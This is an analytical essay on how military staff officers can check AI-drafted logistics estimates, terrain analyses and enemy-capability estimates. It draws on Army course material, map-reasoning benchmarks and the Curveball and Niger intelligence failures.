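Language models can also produce logistics figures that are harder to trace. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compares requirements written by models with an expert's. One model-written logistics requirement for an unmanned ground vehicle was at least 336 hours without resupply. The expert required the vehicle to be available more than 80% of the time and listed the quantities needed to calculate this, such as the average time between failures. Since 336 hours is exactly two weeks, the figure may be a round number that looks precise only because it was converted into hours.

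### A right total beside a wrong calculation

In the last section's fuel example, a false rate made a wrong total look right. The reverse happens in the U.S. Army's *Petroleum Requirements Computation*, a lesson from an old course for Quartermaster officers, who handle supply. The exercise is to find the daily fuel needs of two light infantry divisions in Honduras, each with 10,762 people. The lesson first doubles this to get 21,524 people. It then gives the gasoline calculation as

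10,762 × 2.4273 = 52,245 gallons a day

That multiplication gives 26,123. But 52,245 is the correct product for 21,524 people, so the total is right for two divisions and the printed calculation is wrong. The U.S. Army lesson has the same error in its lines for diesel and jet fuel. The writer probably calculated all three totals with the right number but wrote out the working with the wrong one. The text comes from a website that reposts Army courses, so a copyist could have introduced the error, but this is less likely because all three lines have it.

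An officer who recalculated the printed line and trusted the result would replace a correct total with a total half as large. A more careful officer would notice that the two totals differ by a factor of two, reread the question, and see that there are two divisions. A line that fails an arithmetic check needs further investigation, but the error may be in the working rather than the answer.

Even the correct total is only a rough guide to how much fuel the divisions would burn. The lesson recommends a rate per person only for early planning, and never for a force smaller than a corps, which normally has several divisions. In a related course, the U.S. Army ranks the per-person method last of five. The total also depends on the region chosen. The Honduras example uses the rates for the Panama Canal Zone, but the lesson's diesel rate for Europe is nearly seven times as high.

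### Five checks, in order of effort

No study appears to have timed how long officers take to check supply estimates. The order below is inferred from what each check requires.

| Check | What the officer compares the draft with | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A calculator | A wrong product or sum |
| Unit counts | Personnel and maintenance reports | Soldiers or vehicles missing or counted twice |
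| Planning factor | The current table for that climate and activity | A wrong, outdated or misapplied rate |
| Current stocks | Recent status reports, and a call to the unit if they look odd | Supplies that the unit does not have |
| Combat intensity | The operations plan and the intelligence estimate | Unrealistic running hours or ammunition use |

The easiest checks don't necessarily catch the largest errors. Leaving out one of the 14 Bradleys would lower the fuel total by 7%, while applying the rate for rugged terrain to all 24 hours would raise it by 160%, to 6,048 gallons.

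Counts go out of date quickly. In McLachlan's example, a unit reports in the morning that 90% of its equipment is ready to fight, and combat losses reduce this to 70% by nightfall. For the Bradley company, that would be a drop from about 13 working vehicles to 10.

To check a factor, an officer has to know which table applies and find the number in it. Johnson and Coryell allow 6 pounds of ice per person per day in a desert and 3 in the Arctic, so a draft that used the Arctic rate for a desert unit would quote a genuine Army rate but provide half the ice the unit needs. The table may also be obsolete. Many of the Army's older factors come from a manual published in 1987, and Reith and colleagues report that the Army withdrew its approval of that data in 1994. Copies of the manual and of courses based on it are still online, where AI developers could have collected them as training data. An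 officer could trace a draft's fuel rate to the manual and confirm that it was quoted accurately, but the rate would still be unapproved.

The systems that planners use also change. Johnson and Coryell refer ammunition planners to the Total Ammunition Management Information System, which the Army expected to replace with TACTMIS and retire on October 30, 2026, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Army fields new system for sweeping munitions planning, management*.

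### Errors in status reports

Planners rely on a unit's logistics status report (LOGSTAT) to find out what the unit has. Companies send these reports to their battalion, which combines them and passes them to the brigade. The reports are supposed to give the stocks on hand and the needs for the next 72 hours.

Barron (2025) writes in *The Trouble with LOGSTATs* that she and other trainers at the National Training Center see some platoons run out of time to count their supplies and report "No change." Other reports arrive late or not at all because a headquarters was moving or the network was down. Staffs then add up what they have received without examining it.

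An officer who checks the model's claim that the tankers are 80% full against the morning report can confirm only that the model copied the figure correctly. If the platoon wrote "No change" instead of measuring its fuel, the 80% figure is from an earlier day.

Units may also disagree about what counts as stock. When a battalion hands its soldiers 350 cases of meals, enough for three days, the meals have left the storeroom but the soldiers have not yet eaten them. A combined arms battalion, which has tanks and infantry, holds more than 24,000 gallons of fuel in its vehicles just after refueling. A draft that counted only the fuel in the battalion's tanker trucks would leave out those gallons.

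These errors put people at risk. In Barron's example, each combined arms battalion in a brigade asks for 5,000 gallons of fuel that it has no room for. The brigade then requests more than 15,000 unneeded gallons, which puts four large tankers and eight soldiers on the road. Each battalion's support company also sends out an extra fuel truck with two more soldiers.

Barron proposes comparing each report with a forecast. If a company's fuel falls from 100% to 15% and it has done nothing that would explain the drop, the battalion's supply officer should call the company. The staff should also compare its forecasts with what units used and change the planning factors if the forecasts are repeatedly wrong. Both checks work only if the forecast and the report come from different information. If a model fills a gap in the report with the forecast figure, the two will agree regardless of how much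 fuel the company has.

Paddock and Kilbride (2026), in *Automating Reporting for Better AI*, think the underlying reports are also unreliable. They write that units adjust them to avoid scrutiny, make their accounts match or compensate for missing information, though rarely out of malice. Officers told Wong and Gerras similar things about training records. Soldiers also still measure the fuel in a tanker with a wooden stick. Paddock and Kilbride warn that AI working from such data will give advice that looks precise but is wrong.

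They work at the Army's AI Integration Center and want the Army to replace much of this reporting with cheap sensors. Their account shows that the faults exist but gives no figures for how often reports are wrong. The sensors may take time to arrive. In one Army experiment, getting a handful of fault codes from four tanks into a command system took a special software upgrade and days of work on each tank.

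### How much fighting to expect

Even perfect reports would show only what a unit has now. The staff also has to estimate how much the unit will use. In the 1987 manual, the U.S. Army cautioned that consumption could vary considerably with the mission, the area and the intensity of combat.

In one of the Army's older fuel methods, planners calculate the gallons needed, then multiply the result by separate factors for combat, terrain and climate. If a draft sets each factor 20% too low, the total is about half of what it should be, yet an officer could find all three factors plausible.

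The Army's course ranks past consumption data as the best basis for a fuel estimate if the vehicles, distances, weather and terrain match. Johnson and Coryell advise against relying mainly on such data for a new operation, because an attack in a temperate forest and one in a desert consume supplies at very different rates. The two positions are compatible, but a language model with last month's order in its files may not check whether conditions match.

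In *From Reactive to Proactive*, Payne and Tan (2026) acknowledge this problem in their own work on artillery ammunition at the XVIII Airborne Corps. Their forecast assumed units would fire their entire allowance every day and every planned resupply would arrive. The first assumption usually makes forecast stocks too low, and the second makes them too high. The errors could cancel out and make the forecast look accurate until a week of light firing or a lost convoy made one error larger than the other.

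The supply section cannot check a fuel estimate alone. It can look up how much fuel a Bradley burns in an hour, but how many hours the vehicle will run depends on the operations plan, and the plan may depend on what the intelligence section expects the enemy to do.

### Trials of AI for logistics plans

In March 2024, the Pentagon tested generative AI on logistics plans during GIDE 9, one of a series of experiments held every 90 days. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the series, described the test at an event hosted by the think tank CSIS, *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). Logistics staff from several commands had very little time to recommend how to move supplies. Some used an AI tool that let them check its sources, and others worked without it. According to Breaking Defense, the assessors did not know which group had written each plan.

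This was a sensible design, and the participants worked in logistics, unlike the people in most of the experiments on explanations. But when the interviewer asked for the results, Strohmeyer said only that AI had shown "a lot of value" for certain uses, such as finding changes in road networks and writing first drafts. He gave no figures and did not say which group's plans were better, how many errors they contained or how often people opened the sources. The models have also improved greatly since then.

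Later trials have produced more claims about speed than accuracy. Payne and Tan's ammunition project took part in two exercises in 2025. In May, the link between the artillery's fire-control software and their stock display kept failing. In August, it held throughout the exercise with systems from three companies, one of which also generated resupply plans. Payne and Tan report this as a success, but they do not say how good the plans were. Soldiers still had to enter the type and number of rounds at the gun by hand, so planners still needed status reports to verify the stocks.

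Several commands are testing a larger system, the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, until at least March 2027. Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026), an article presented by the technology company Zebra, cites Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey of Northern Command, who says AI can assess a disruption such as a closed port in seconds, while a group with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks. He also says it can flag conflicts among the thousands of rows in a deployment plan. An officer can check what the tool flags far more easily than what it misses, as with a bot's summary of spot reports.

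The Marines are testing whether a tool from Tagup can shorten data gathering from several days to hours. Tagup told reporters that using the tool in medical logistics had cut purchasing costs by 25% "with no compromise to readiness," but Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) gives no independent figures. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), General Randall Reed, the head of Transportation Command, says that AI is making planning faster and better but offers no measurements.

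The military can count planning errors, as it did in an Air Force experiment that Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January. The best of several AI tools produced tactical plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. The experiment was not about logistics, and comparing professionals with the best of several tools favors AI somewhat. The military could run a similar trial for supply by planting wrong rates, counts and running hours in draft estimates and recording which ones logistics officers caught, with and without access to the sources.

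## Checking terrain analysis

An officer can check most of a supply estimate with a calculator, a table of rates and a few reports. A terrain analysis describes a whole area, so checking it requires a map and sometimes a visit. Language models mostly write terrain analyses as sentences, which are a poor format for them.

### What a terrain team produces

The US Army's *Geospatial Engineering* (2024), a manual for the soldiers who specialize in terrain, lists five things for leaders to analyze:

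- observation and fields of fire: what each side can see, and what its weapons can cover from a given position
- avenues of approach: the paths by which an attacker can reach an objective
- key terrain: ground that gives a marked advantage to whichever side holds it
- obstacles: natural or man-made features that block or slow movement
- cover and concealment: protection from fire, and protection from being seen

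These affect one another. Woods that hide a platoon also limit what it can see and shoot at.

The team also draws an overlay, a map layer that shows where forces can move. Easy ground stays blank, diagonal lines mark ground that slows a unit down, and cross-hatching marks ground a unit can hardly cross without outside help.

To make the overlay, the team first calculates slope from elevation. A rise of 10 meters over a horizontal distance of 50 meters is a slope of 20%. The team then grades the soil, vegetation and water by how much they would slow a given kind of vehicle, adds roads, bridges and buildings, and combines the layers. A patch of ground stays blank only if no layer shows anything that would hinder the vehicle, so boggy ground is marked even where the slope is gentle.

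Some layers are much more reliable than others. Aircraft and satellites can measure elevation over a wide area, but soil data normally requires extensive field sampling. Soil also changes with the weather. Vehicles move very well on dry silt, which quickly becomes deep, soft mud when wet. According to *Developing the Combined Obstacles Overlay*, an Army training text, the overlay reflects average weather and ground conditions, so a blank area may be impassable after a week of rain. Bridges need a rating for the weight they can carry, and some of the methods engineers use to rate them are more accurate than others.

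When a mission arrives, the team lists the gaps in its data and estimates how long they will take to fill. An officer checking a terrain draft could start with that list. If the draft confidently describes the soil in a valley that nobody has sampled, the description is probably based on little evidence.

### Why sentences are hard to check

Suppose a draft says that a column can follow the stream north to the sawmill and then cross the low ridge behind the village, because woods hide the column from the hill to the east and the ground is firm. To check this, an officer has to find six features on the map, work out what someone on the hill could see, and look up the soil. If there are two low ridges behind the village, the officer also has to guess which one the draft means.

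In the maze experiments, people accepted more wrong answers with written directions than with highlighted routes. Written explanations of terrain are like those directions, though this comparison is an inference, since a maze has no soil or sightlines. Terrain explanations are probably harder to check than directions such as "left, up, right", which have only one meaning.

If the draft instead showed the route on the overlay, the officer could see at a glance whether it crossed a hatched area. But the hatching is an estimate, unlike the walls of a maze, so a route that avoids it may still run through mud even though it matches the team's data.

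Some planning tools can't yet draw such a route well. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted a commercial Palantir platform to devise plans for battalions. They said the platform's most notable limitation was its lack of robust visual graphics.

### A march time and its distance

A draft says that a column will reach the linkup in 90 minutes because the route is 36 kilometers long and the column averages 24 kilometers an hour. The division is right, and an officer can confirm it without a map. But if the road distance is really 48 kilometers, the march will take 120 minutes. That 30-minute error equals the smallest time-distance error the section chiefs caught at Fort Polk.

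An officer can quickly catch some wrong distances by comparing them with the straight-line distance on the map. A road can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends, so if the two points are 40 kilometers apart, a 36-kilometer road is impossible. If they are 33 kilometers apart, road distances of 36 and 48 kilometers are both possible, and the officer has to measure the route. Mapping software does this in seconds if the draft lists the roads. If it doesn't, the officer must first work out which route the distance refers to.

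The distance can also be wrong even though the software measured it correctly. Suppose the 36-kilometer route crosses a bridge that is down, and the detour adds 12 kilometers. The software will keep returning 36 kilometers until someone enters the closure, so an officer who measures the route again will get the same wrong distance.

### One look or a full search

A report that the bridge is down is enough to refute the claim that the 36-kilometer route is open. Other terrain claims take far more work to test.

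| Claim in the draft | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is standing | One look at the bridge | The same look |
| This route is open | One blockage anywhere along it | A check of the whole route |
| This is the fastest route | One faster route | A comparison with every alternative |
| The enemy's tanks have no other approach | One other usable approach | A search of the whole area |

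A single observation could refute any of these claims, but only the first two specify where the officer should look. A scout who spends a day looking for another approach and finds none has not shown that none exists. The shortest-route version of the maze has the same problem.

The number of possible routes grows very quickly with distance. On a square grid of streets, 184,756 equally short routes connect two corners that are ten blocks apart in each direction. Routing software can still find the fastest road route almost at once, because it can rule out most routes without examining them one by one, but the answer holds only for the roads and closures in the database. The overlay does a similar job for movement off the roads, but it depends on the soil data. A claim that the enemy has no other approach is therefore only as reliable as the team's knowledge of the worst-surveyed ground in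 the area.

### Models working from memory

A model may or may not have searched at all, depending on whether it worked from memory, looked at a picture of a map or called mapping software. In *LimoBench*, Choudhary, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared working from memory with calling mapping software. They wrote 82 questions about West Lafayette, Indiana, such as how far one place is from another by bicycle or which supermarkets are nearest to a school. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered 3.1% correctly from memory and 99.3% with tools for searching a map database and calculating routes. Giving the model more time to reason without the tools made little difference.

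The questions required street-level precision, and a staff could often use a less precise answer. But in a smaller trial, models without tools misplaced locations by hundreds of meters to several kilometers. They generally did worse in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York, probably because people write less about smaller places. Most battlefields are also less well documented than New York.

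Models can also struggle with a route they are given. *TurnBack* (2025) tested whether models could reverse walking directions, as a staff might when planning a column's return. On the easy routes, typically under a kilometer with three to five turns, the reversed directions led back to the start only 4.0% to 11.9% of the time. The models' confidence scores were still high. Newer models may do better.

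### Models looking at a map

*MapReason-OSM* (Venkatanarayanan and Isaac, 2026) tested seven models on street maps of ten American downtowns and checked their answers against the road network behind each map. The table gives scores out of 1 for the two strongest models.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a legal route through a required point | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Find a route around a closed road | 0.56 | 0.57 |
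| Choose the depot that can serve the most points | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Choose the site with the shortest total road distance | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The route scores in the first row count any legal route, even if it isn't the shortest, so that task requires no comparison with alternatives. The task in the last row requires a full search, and both models did about as well as chance on it. The researchers made that task especially hard by discarding every map on which the site that looked nearest was the right answer. Judging by eye would sometimes work on ordinary maps.

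The models also changed their answers when the researchers showed them the same map at a different zoom level. Agreement between GPT-5.5's answers at the two zoom levels averaged 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. If a model chooses different sites at different zoom levels, at least one choice is wrong. Asking twice is therefore a quick way to expose some errors, but matching answers are only weak evidence that a choice is right.

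Contour maps, which show height with lines, cause a different mistake. In *TerraArt*, Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu (2026) asked models whether a marked point was higher or lower than most of its surroundings. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 99% of the time when the nearest printed height belonged to the innermost labeled line around the point, but 59% when it belonged to the next line out. Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 99% to 75% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 96% to 48%. The models could usually read the numbers but attached them to the wrong lines.

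This kind of error can change a decision about a route. The researchers drew trails on real Japanese terrain and asked ten openly available models whether each trail crossed a certain height. Seven did significantly worse when the misleading label was the nearer one, and Gemma-4 31B's score fell from 83% to 37%. The researchers had placed those labels to mislead, but in a small check on maps with ordinary labels, only one of the ten models did significantly worse where the nearest label was misleading.

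The contour error seems easy for people to spot. Two of the researchers answered such questions without being told which labels were misleading, and 107 of their 108 answers were right. The sample is small and these readers were unusually well prepared, but the result suggests that an officer with the map could catch many of these errors quickly.

Software can provide information that a model would otherwise have to estimate from a map image. *MapAgent* (2025) gave models access to map services as well as the image, and routing accuracy rose by 24.46% for one model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B.

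### Models with mapping software

GPT-6 Luna's score of 99.3% shows that a model can use good tools well. The correct answers came from the same map data as the tools, so the score is not evidence that the map was accurate. Each question also had a single definite answer, and the tools closely matched the questions.

Scores were much lower when tasks combined several requirements. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models tools for searching for places, finding routes, and checking traffic and weather. A typical task was to plan a trip that included a 20-minute stop and reached its destination within 65 minutes. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best overall, succeeding on 27.8% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best on route planning, with 31.4%. Models most often failed because they made claims that nothing they had looked up supported.

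The researchers then changed conditions while the models were working, for example by adding a traffic disruption. On matched tasks, the average success rate fell from 19.1% to 5.7%, and to 4.0% when unrelated changes occurred too. The models made most of their queries early and often didn't check again. After a relevant change, they queried what had changed in only about a fifth of runs. When the researchers gave three of the models every relevant update, those models averaged 16.3% success, compared with 21.9% when nothing changed.

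The result is directly relevant to the broken bridge, although city trips differ from military marches and these models are a generation behind the newest ones. A model that measured the route on Monday may not check it again after Tuesday's report, so the officer should ask when the model last checked the route as well as what distance it found. The changes hurt route planning less than most other tasks. The researchers suggest that this is because an ordinary route query already includes current traffic. If a staff's mapping software added closures as scouts reported them, a model would get the new distance by repeating the query.

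### Military tests

None of these civilian tests asked a model to judge off-road movement from soil and slope. *Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to staff work. The team, which included Army Research Laboratory researchers, had experts write questions about an operation order and maps from a training scenario. Models could open the files and view the maps. On 60 questions, GPT-4o scored 58.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 51.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 26.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 21.7%.

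That ranking is weak evidence of which model understands terrain best, because the researchers stopped each model after ten steps and the wordier ones often ran out of steps before they answered. All four models are also well behind those available now. *WARBENCH* (2026), a larger test of military decisions, found that complex terrain lowered the performance of every category of model, but it also didn't test whether officers could spot the wrong answers.

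Palnitkar and colleagues found that GPT-4o got 15 of the 20 hardest questions right but only 8 of the 20 easiest, which needed just one source. They explain that models tended to answer simple-looking questions from memory instead of opening the files. The distance between two towns is that kind of question, so a staff that connects its drafting tool to mapping software can't assume that the software measured the 36 kilometers in the draft. The officer needs to see the route the software returned, or measure the distance again.

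## Checking estimates of enemy capability

An officer who doubts a draft terrain analysis can often send someone to look at the ground. An enemy estimate is harder to check because the enemy moves, hides and tries to mislead, and much of the best evidence is secret. The officer checking the estimate may therefore lack permission to see a report that would prove it wrong.

### The layers of an enemy estimate

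Suppose a draft says that an enemy battalion's tanks can hit targets 2,000 meters away, that the battalion is in a town 20 kilometers to the north, that 25 of its 31 tanks work and have three days' ammunition, and that it will counterattack tomorrow. The table lists these claims separately, starting with the one that is usually easiest to check. The order is inferred from the evidence each claim needs, since nobody appears to have timed such checks.

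| Layer | What would settle the claim | Who can see that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment characteristics | Test firings, or a captured tank | Anyone with a reference guide, for most older equipment |
| Order of battle | Fresh imagery, intercepted radio traffic, a scout's report | Scouts and intelligence staff, and sometimes buyers of commercial imagery |
| Readiness and stocks | A count inside the enemy's units and depots | The enemy, and the few people cleared to read intercepts or agents' reports |
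| Intent | The attack itself | Nobody, until it happens |

A tank keeps the same gun for years. A draft might give the range of an older version, but an officer with the right guide can catch the error in minutes.

An order of battle lists which units exist and where they are. A battalion may exist for decades, but its location can change overnight. A commercial satellite photograph might show 31 tanks in a town on Monday, but not which battalion owns them, whether some are decoys, or where they went on Tuesday.

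Analysts can rarely count an enemy's working engines or full ammunition racks, so they often estimate what the enemy could have. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably had between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical weapons agents, though they admitted they had little specific information. They based the range largely on gaps in Iraq's declarations, its capacity to make the agents and the size of its stocks before the 1991 Gulf War. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991.

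The same investigators concluded that Saddam Hussein had always meant to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended. Someone could therefore have been right about his intent but badly wrong about his capability, which is a good reason to check the two separately. Intent is harder to check because the enemy commander may not have decided yet, and even an intercepted order may be a plant, or the commander may cancel it an hour later.

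### Who is allowed to look

The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the damage its release would do. To open a document, a reader must have the right level of clearance and need the document for their work. Agencies place their most sensitive sources and programs in compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. A brigade's intelligence officer with a top-secret clearance could still not know that another agency had intercepted the order for tomorrow's counterattack.

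Someone who can open a report may still not learn who supplied the information, often for good reason. In 2003, CIA officers warned that exposing one Iraqi source would lead to the killing of the family he had left behind.

Other information stays secret because procedures are slow. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes an October memo that attributed "dysfunction" to outdated classification and declassification rules and started a trial of AI to manage sensitive information. Faster declassification would let more officers check more claims, but living sources would still need protection.

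When an officer can't see the evidence for a claim, checking it takes so much effort that it is never the best choice, so the officer needs another way to decide how far to trust the claim.

### Several reports with one origin

Secrecy about sources also makes it hard to tell how many sources there are. In circular reporting, several reports seem to confirm one another but all come from the same source.

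Suppose a staff thinks there is an even chance that the battalion is in the town. A report placing it there is three times as likely if the battalion is there as if it isn't. One such report raises the chance to 75%, and three independent reports raise it to 96%. But if all three repeat one scout's message, the chance is still 75%.

In 2003, after the CIA concluded that documents describing an Iraqi uranium deal with Niger were forgeries, it recalled three earlier reports that had relied on them. Anyone who had counted the reports as separate evidence would have overestimated the support for the deal, because all three depended on the same forged documents.

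A language model summarizing public material could also make one source look like several. Given three news stories that all quote one official, it might write that "multiple sources" place the battalion in the town. An officer who opened the stories would find the claim in each, and would discover the overlap only by tracing where each reporter got it. That may take a few minutes with newspapers, but with secret reports, only someone who knows the sources' identities may be able to do it.

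### What the intelligence directives require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has rules that help readers judge evidence they didn't collect. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, sets nine standards for analysis. Among other things, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate reported information from their own assumptions and judgments, and assess plausible alternatives. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators, which are events that would change the judgment if observed. The standards date from 2007, and the director approved them again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*.

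ICD 203 also assigns probability ranges to terms. "Likely" means a 55% to 80% chance, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. In the example above, counting one scout's message three times would move the claim from "likely" to "almost certain."

Likelihood is separate from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and logic behind a judgment. An analyst might think a counterattack likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it relies on a single old report. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so "we assess with high confidence that a counterattack is likely" breaks the rule. An officer can spot this error without seeing the evidence, but correcting the sentence won't make the judgment sounder.

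The companion directive, ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, says analysts must add an endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source and should cite the most original source they can use. They must also describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as its age, motives or possible deception. ODNI strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, including which ones meaningfully corroborate one another. An analyst who followed these rules would have to trace the three news stories back to the one official behind them.

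Citations can't be more sensitive than the product that contains them. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) directs agencies to write versions at the lowest classification that still protects their secrets, so that more people can read them. For these versions, ICD 206 requires agencies to alter the sourcing or, if necessary, remove it. The officers with the least access to the evidence may therefore get the least detailed description of it. Sometimes an unclassified reference number remains, and an officer can give it to a colleague with access and ask whether the original supports the claim.

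Agencies may also send out an urgent product without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. The Fort Polk brigade wrote each of its orders in about 23 hours, so the sources could arrive weeks after the attack.

ICD 206 applies to products that agencies send to outside readers, if the agencies have listed that type of product. A brigade's internal estimate probably falls outside the directive, but a staff can still ask its drafting tool for the information the directive requires.

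The most specific citation rule for AI came in December 2024, when ODNI standardized how agencies cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI, according to Federal News Network. Until then, ICD 203 and ICD 206 had not covered how analysts should document their use of an AI tool, according to Pangea Research. Such a citation shows that a model was involved, but the reliability of a model's statement about the tank battalion depends on its sources, so the reader still needs the underlying report.

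No public standard appears to exist specifically for model-drafted enemy estimates, and AI training for personnel is also at an early stage. Graham (2026), in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*, reported in December that the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was working on requirements that a senior training official called "very basic."

### Which models run on which networks

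The Pentagon gives each computing environment an impact level, which limits the data it may hold. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil are approved for Impact Level 5, the highest for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Impact Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7 covers highly restricted data (Federal News Network, 2026, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*).

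In May 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to supply AI for both classified levels. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department), gives no date for when officers would get it. By September, commercial models were already running in some classified systems, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, with suppliers and security levels that varied by workspace (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). James Mazol told the conference that Harper covered that the department would also extend frontier models to special access programs, which have some of the tightest restrictions.

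A staff with only an unclassified AI tool can use it to produce a fluent enemy estimate. Suppose the model places an enemy tank battalion in a town because of news photographs taken last week, while a secret report from this morning places it in a forest 15 kilometers away. The model can't read the report, and neither can an officer who works only on the unclassified network. An officer who checked the draft's citations would find them accurate, because the photographs are genuine and did show the battalion in the town.

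An officer with access to the secret network could check the draft there and find the mistake. But correcting "town" to "forest" in the unclassified file could reveal what the secret report contained, so the officer would have to keep the corrected version on the secret network. The unclassified draft would remain wrong, and a model that reused it could repeat the error.

Some officials may make this mismatch more common by requiring staff to use AI. One told Vincent that staff could not bring in a product unless they had run it through AI at least once. Where the only AI available is unclassified, such a rule would encourage staff to start with what public sources contain.

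Putting models on classified networks would solve part of the problem. A model on a secret network could read that morning's report, but not a top-secret intercept that contradicted it. In a system with compartments, the model would also have to draw only on material each user is permitted to see, so two officers could ask the same question and get different answers, and neither could see why.

Changing suppliers adds a smaller difficulty, because a section chief who has learned which mistakes one model tends to make has to learn those of its replacement. Emil Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to others.

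### Curveball

People made a similar mistake long before staffs had language models. In early 2000, US intelligence began receiving claims from an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. A foreign intelligence service had interviewed him but would not let the Americans do so, saying he would refuse to speak to them.

The Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball by September 2001. Its officers didn't try to determine whether he was truthful, because they thought their job was to pass the reports on and the analysts' job was to validate them. The analysts could compare his account with other information but had no access to him. They found the account credible because it was detailed, technically feasible and consistent with what they already believed about Iraq.

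In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for senior officials, which stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. It attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, and three other people one each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared one of those three a fabricator but had not recalled his report, and analysts began using it again within months. The estimate also described Curveball as "credible," apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible. Most readers would have taken the word to mean he was reliable.

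Some CIA officers objected. At a heated meeting in December 2002, one argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to certain places, not that he knew of any weapons work there. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The analyst seems to have won the argument, and on February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the United Nations Security Council.

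After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of mobile laboratories. Curveball's former supervisors in Iraq said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program began there. Travel records showed he was abroad in 1998, when he said he was present at an accident that killed 12 workers. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports that May. It suspected he had lied to win asylum.

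The comparison with AI drafts has limits. A model doesn't lie to win asylum, and people remember this case because it went so wrong, so it can't show how often such reviews fail. Still, much like an officer with a model's draft, the analysts could examine the account but not where it came from. They relied on detail and technical accuracy, which language models produce easily. The evidence that finally settled the matter came from personnel histories, travel records and an interview, and rereading the reports could not have provided it.

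### What a reviewer can do without access

An officer can still look for contradictions. The forged Niger documents mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000," which was a Friday, and cited an outdated law. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognized them as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them, while the CIA had gone months without examining them. In the tank example, an officer might notice that the draft lists 25 working tanks on one page and 31 on another. A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but a consistent account may still be a careful invention. Curveball's story was mostly coherent, which was part of its appeal.

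A reviewer can also ask what analysts would have observed if the claim were false. Curveball said that trailers drove through a particular site, but satellite images showed a wall across their path. The wall would be unsurprising if he was lying, but analysts discounted it and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. When United Nations inspectors failed to find the laboratories, a CIA memo presented this as a sign that they were "well hidden."

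That reasoning is wrong because finding nothing can be weak evidence against a claim but can't be evidence for it. Suppose a staff is 80% sure that an enemy column is in a forest, and each of three separate searches would have a 60% chance of finding it there. If all three fail, the chance that the column is there falls to about 20%. If the enemy hides so well that each search has only a 10% chance, three failures still lower the figure slightly, to about 74%. An officer without access may not know who searched, where, or how likely they were to succeed, which makes it hard to judge how much the failures should lower the estimate.

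Comparing rival explanations can show that evidence is weaker than it seems. In 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material to and from Iraqi ammunition depots and concluded that some were probably carrying chemical weapons. Trucks carrying ordinary shells might have looked much the same, in which case the sightings did little to favor either explanation. An unclassified model may be useful because it can suggest alternatives without seeing classified information, much as the Fort Polk brigade's tool generated awkward questions. For the tanks in the town, it might suggest decoys, a different battalion, or a unit that has stopped to refuel. But the true explanation may be missing from the list, and officers may still be unable to get the report that would distinguish between the listed explanations.

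When these tests are inconclusive, the officer can lower the stated confidence. In December 2000, a US intelligence report attributed the claims about Iraqi biological agents to "credible reporting from a single source" and said that the agencies could not confirm production. That was about as much as the evidence supported. By October 2001, an assessment that also relied on Curveball stated without qualification that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents.

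A staff could write the tank claim in the earlier style: "News photographs from last week show tanks in the town. We have not confirmed that they are still there." The commander still has to decide where to put the antitank weapons without knowing where the tanks are now. An independent group with other sources might be able to find out. Until it does, the warning helps only if people keep it when they copy the estimate. At the CIA, criticism of Curveball became milder as officers put it in writing and passed it up the chain, and investigators found no evidence that the agency's leaders ever gave it to Powell.

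## Which products are cheap to check, and which claims reviewers leave unchecked

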